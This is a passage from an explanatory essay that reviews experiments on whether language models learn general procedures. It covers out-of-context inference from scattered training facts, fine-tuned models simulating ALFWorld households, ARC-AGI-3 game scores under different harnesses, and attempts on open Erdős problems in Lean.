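We know what was new to the models in this experiment, but not how far the result extends. A model that has never been trained on the two operations combined has little evidence that they can be, whereas a commercial model is trained on many examples of people combining familiar steps. The number of sums in the training data also determined whether the network that learned modular addition acquired a table or a rule. The result shows that fluent intermediate steps aren't enough to establish that a model has a general procedure, but it doesn't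 show that next-token training can never produce one. A failure caused only by a new format is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a general procedure, because the model may have the procedure but fail to use it when the request is in an unfamiliar format.

### Facts scattered across training documents

An experimenter can also start with a commercial model and teach it something that no single document states. Treutlein and colleagues did this with five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one task, they fine-tuned a model on documents that gave only the distances between a city, identified only by a code name, and other cities, identified by their real names. The model could then name the city.

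Suppose one document gives the city's distance from London as about 340 km. The city could then be anywhere on a circle around London. If a second document places it 880 km from Berlin, only two locations remain, one in northern France and one in the North Sea. If a third places it 1,050 km from Madrid, the city must be Paris. All the trained outputs are distances, so a learner that copied the answer to the most similar training question would reply with a number of kilometres.

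The fine-tuned models stated the hidden information and combined it with what they already knew to do new tasks, without writing out any steps. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In some cases, fine-tuning worked where putting the same examples in the prompt failed, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in the in-context studies.

This success is surprising given the reversal curse, in which models could not reverse a sentence they had learned. The training loss may explain the difference. Learning the reverse would not have lowered the loss for those models, but a network that already encodes Paris's location can reduce its error on all the distance questions at once by treating the code name as another name for Paris. If that is what happens, fine-tuning adds something like an association from a new name to an existing internal state, and that state supports the new answers. Treutlein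 and colleagues leave to future work how the models represent such hidden values.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related inference, in which a model must explain new observations using facts from earlier in its training. The paper suggests that this ability could explain an earlier finding about reliable sources. When later training data agreed with one source and contradicted another, models absorbed more of what the reliable source had stated. These models must have kept some record of each statement's source, or at least of something associated with the source, such as its wording.

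### Simulated households

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models could state a hidden fact. A test of whether a model has learned how a world works should instead require it to predict what happens next. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to simulate text environments, including ALFWorld, a household where an agent does chores such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. The agent types an action, and the fine-tuned model has to produce the environment's reply.

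After training on 40,000 recorded attempts by GPT-4o at ALFWorld chores, two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion weights each predicted more than 99% of replies word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best commercial model tested without fine-tuning, predicted 77% with three examples in its prompt.

To see whether the simulation held up over a whole chore, they let seven different agents act inside it, then replayed the agents' actions in ALFWorld itself. They also tested rooms with altered layouts and types of room that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For the smaller model, the average success rates were:

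| Test | In ALFWorld | In the simulation | Simulated actions replayed in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test games | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Known room type, new layout | 53.6% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| New room types or layouts | 56.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

If the simulation had allowed impossible actions, the agents would have succeeded far more often in it than in the replay. They did not, even in new kinds of room, so it is very unlikely that the model had merely memorised particular houses.

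However, the simulating model's prompt described the complete starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards. The agents did not have this description. In one example, cabinet 3 is closed and has a mug in it. When an agent opens that cabinet, the model can copy the correct reply from the prompt. If the agent takes the mug, leaves and comes back, the model can no longer copy the reply, because it must now leave out the mug. So the experiment tests whether the model can apply the household's rules to a layout it has been given, not whether it can work out the layout.

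The new rooms were also new only relative to the fine-tuning data. ALFWorld has been public since 2021, and both models had been trained on a large amount of text about kitchens and bathrooms before Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them.

In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, accuracy depended on which agents had produced the training data. The researchers divided an agent's success rate in the replay by its success rate in the real environment, so 1 means that nothing was lost. For GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent, the ratio was 0.49 when the simulation had trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o. It rose to 0.81 when the 4,000 attempts came from four agents. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had a similar weakness, since competent behaviour shows little of what happens after a mistake. (GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds, so the improvement amounts to roughly 20 successes instead of 12 in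 about 200 games.)

GPT-4o's ratio was only 0.56 in WebShop, an imitation online shop, but this failure had a simpler cause. The model had to make up the search results, which it could not have predicted however much it knew about shopping. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio rose to nearly 1. Anyone who scored only the original simulation would have mistaken a lack of information for a poor model of the shop.

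Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that their models "maintain coherent latent state", but their evidence is entirely behavioural. They didn't probe the models for the mug's location or alter any internal representation of it to see whether the replies changed accordingly, although they had access to the weights and could have done both.

### Interactive puzzles with undisclosed rules

The small turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 also come with no stated rules or other instructions. A player has to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released the games in March 2026. To limit leakage into training data, the foundation reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this practice for earlier versions of the test.

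Scores reflect how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level at the launch:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score can't exceed 100%, and the human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%. One that completes every level in twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, so a low score doesn't mean that a model failed to work out the rules. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

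Scores rose quickly. The second column below uses the standard harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and returns its move. The third uses a harness with context management designed by the model's own developer:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (highest score reported at the release in March) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
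| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The March score comes from The Decoder's report on the launch. The last three rows come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a secondhand report in a small technology outlet, so they are less certain than the others. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

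### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores come from the same model run with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, July 2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about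 a sixth.

OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it. Those runs also suggest that keeping the reasoning is only part of the explanation. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the developer's context management still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the summaries may matter at least as much. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with "none" than with "low", which scored 17.5%. This may be because a model with no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

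In Gallistel and Matzel's terms, the standard harness interferes with memory more than with learning. A model may work out that a switch opens a gate but not write it down, and then have to discover it again. An ant that lost its running total after every leg would fail to get home for a similar reason. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn the rules. But deciding what to write down is a useful ability, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness.

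Convention partly determines which help counts as fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. At the launch, with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the knowledge in that harness didn't transfer. Scores from different harnesses shouldn't be compared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published.

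Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 competition's prize for papers with a harness that stores everything the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code. The record resembles Lampinen and colleagues' store of episodes, except that the model has to find the relevant episode itself.

### What the games show about learning

Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels when run with its developer's context management. That is hard to explain if Astra was learning a table of inputs and outputs by trial and error. It evidently learned something general from a few moves.

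Astra's notes give some idea of what it was tracking. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player faces. Like the ant's pair of totals, the coordinates store a position for use in the next move. In a different setup where Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for fights and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what it then saw.

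These records closely resemble representations, but they are outside the network and don't by themselves show how the network uses them. ARC Prize describes the notes but doesn't test what happens when someone alters one. On the standard harness, an experimenter could change (24,20) to another position and see whether the next moves fit the false position or the one on the screen. This would be harder on the developer's harness, because its retained reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize, so there is less evidence about how the model achieved its higher score there.

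Games that are meant to be new to a model may also resemble its training data. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the actual tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

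When a model states the rules of a game before playing it, that is a sign that it recognises the type of game, which an associative theorist can easily explain. The second game resembles Wu and colleagues' altered tasks, and the result suggests that the same kind of gap persisted in at least one much newer model. But this is only one game, and Ning can't tell from the scores what data Anthropic trained the model on.

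### Open mathematical problems

The surest way to keep an answer out of the training data is to ask a question that nobody has answered. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected the 68 that Bloom thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. These 68 problems form a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress.

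In FrontierMath Erdős, a model has to prove or disprove 68 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per statement with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving one statement with a counterexample for $218 and proving another for $247. The other four models solved none.

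The model can't have memorized either answer, because no proof or disproof was known in August 2026. A lucky guess is also implausible, since Lean would reject an argument with a gap. But every method the model used may have been in its training data. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that drew on an existing branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians also mostly apply known methods to new problems, so this is no reason to dismiss the achievement. But it does mean that we can't tell from a solved problem how the model found the method, or whether it tried many and kept the one that Lean accepted.

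The 66 failures are harder to interpret because each attempt ended when the money or time ran out. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved three more problems. Each solution cost between $363 and $1,384, above the limit in the main run. So the budget limit probably caused at least three of the failures.

Having to write the proof in Lean also makes the task harder. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages, but the formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model might find such a proof and have no realistic chance of formalising it for $300.

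By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The unsolved problems will stay useful for testing new models, but solutions to the others may enter training data. Epoch can exclude any problem solved before a model's training cutoff, which leaves fewer problems for each new model.

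### Behaviour and internal evidence

Outsiders can't examine the activations of most of these models, so the studies mainly show what the models can do. Evidence from inside a network could narrow down how they do it, but so far it comes mostly from small networks and open-weight models.

The table gives one experiment for each combination. "No internal evidence" means that the researchers tested only behaviour and did not look inside the network.

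| | Internal evidence | No internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Success on new tasks** | Othello-GPT predicted legal moves for altered boards that no game could reach. It uses a representation of the board. | GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar games, as ARC Prize reports. It did more than repeat trained answers, but its internal state is unknown. |
| **Failure on new tasks** | Lepori and colleagues' open-weight models held a map of the grid but mostly couldn't apply a rule to it. The information was there, and the difficulty was partly in using it. | GPT-4 did worse under altered rules in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. It may have lacked a general procedure or carried one out unreliably. |
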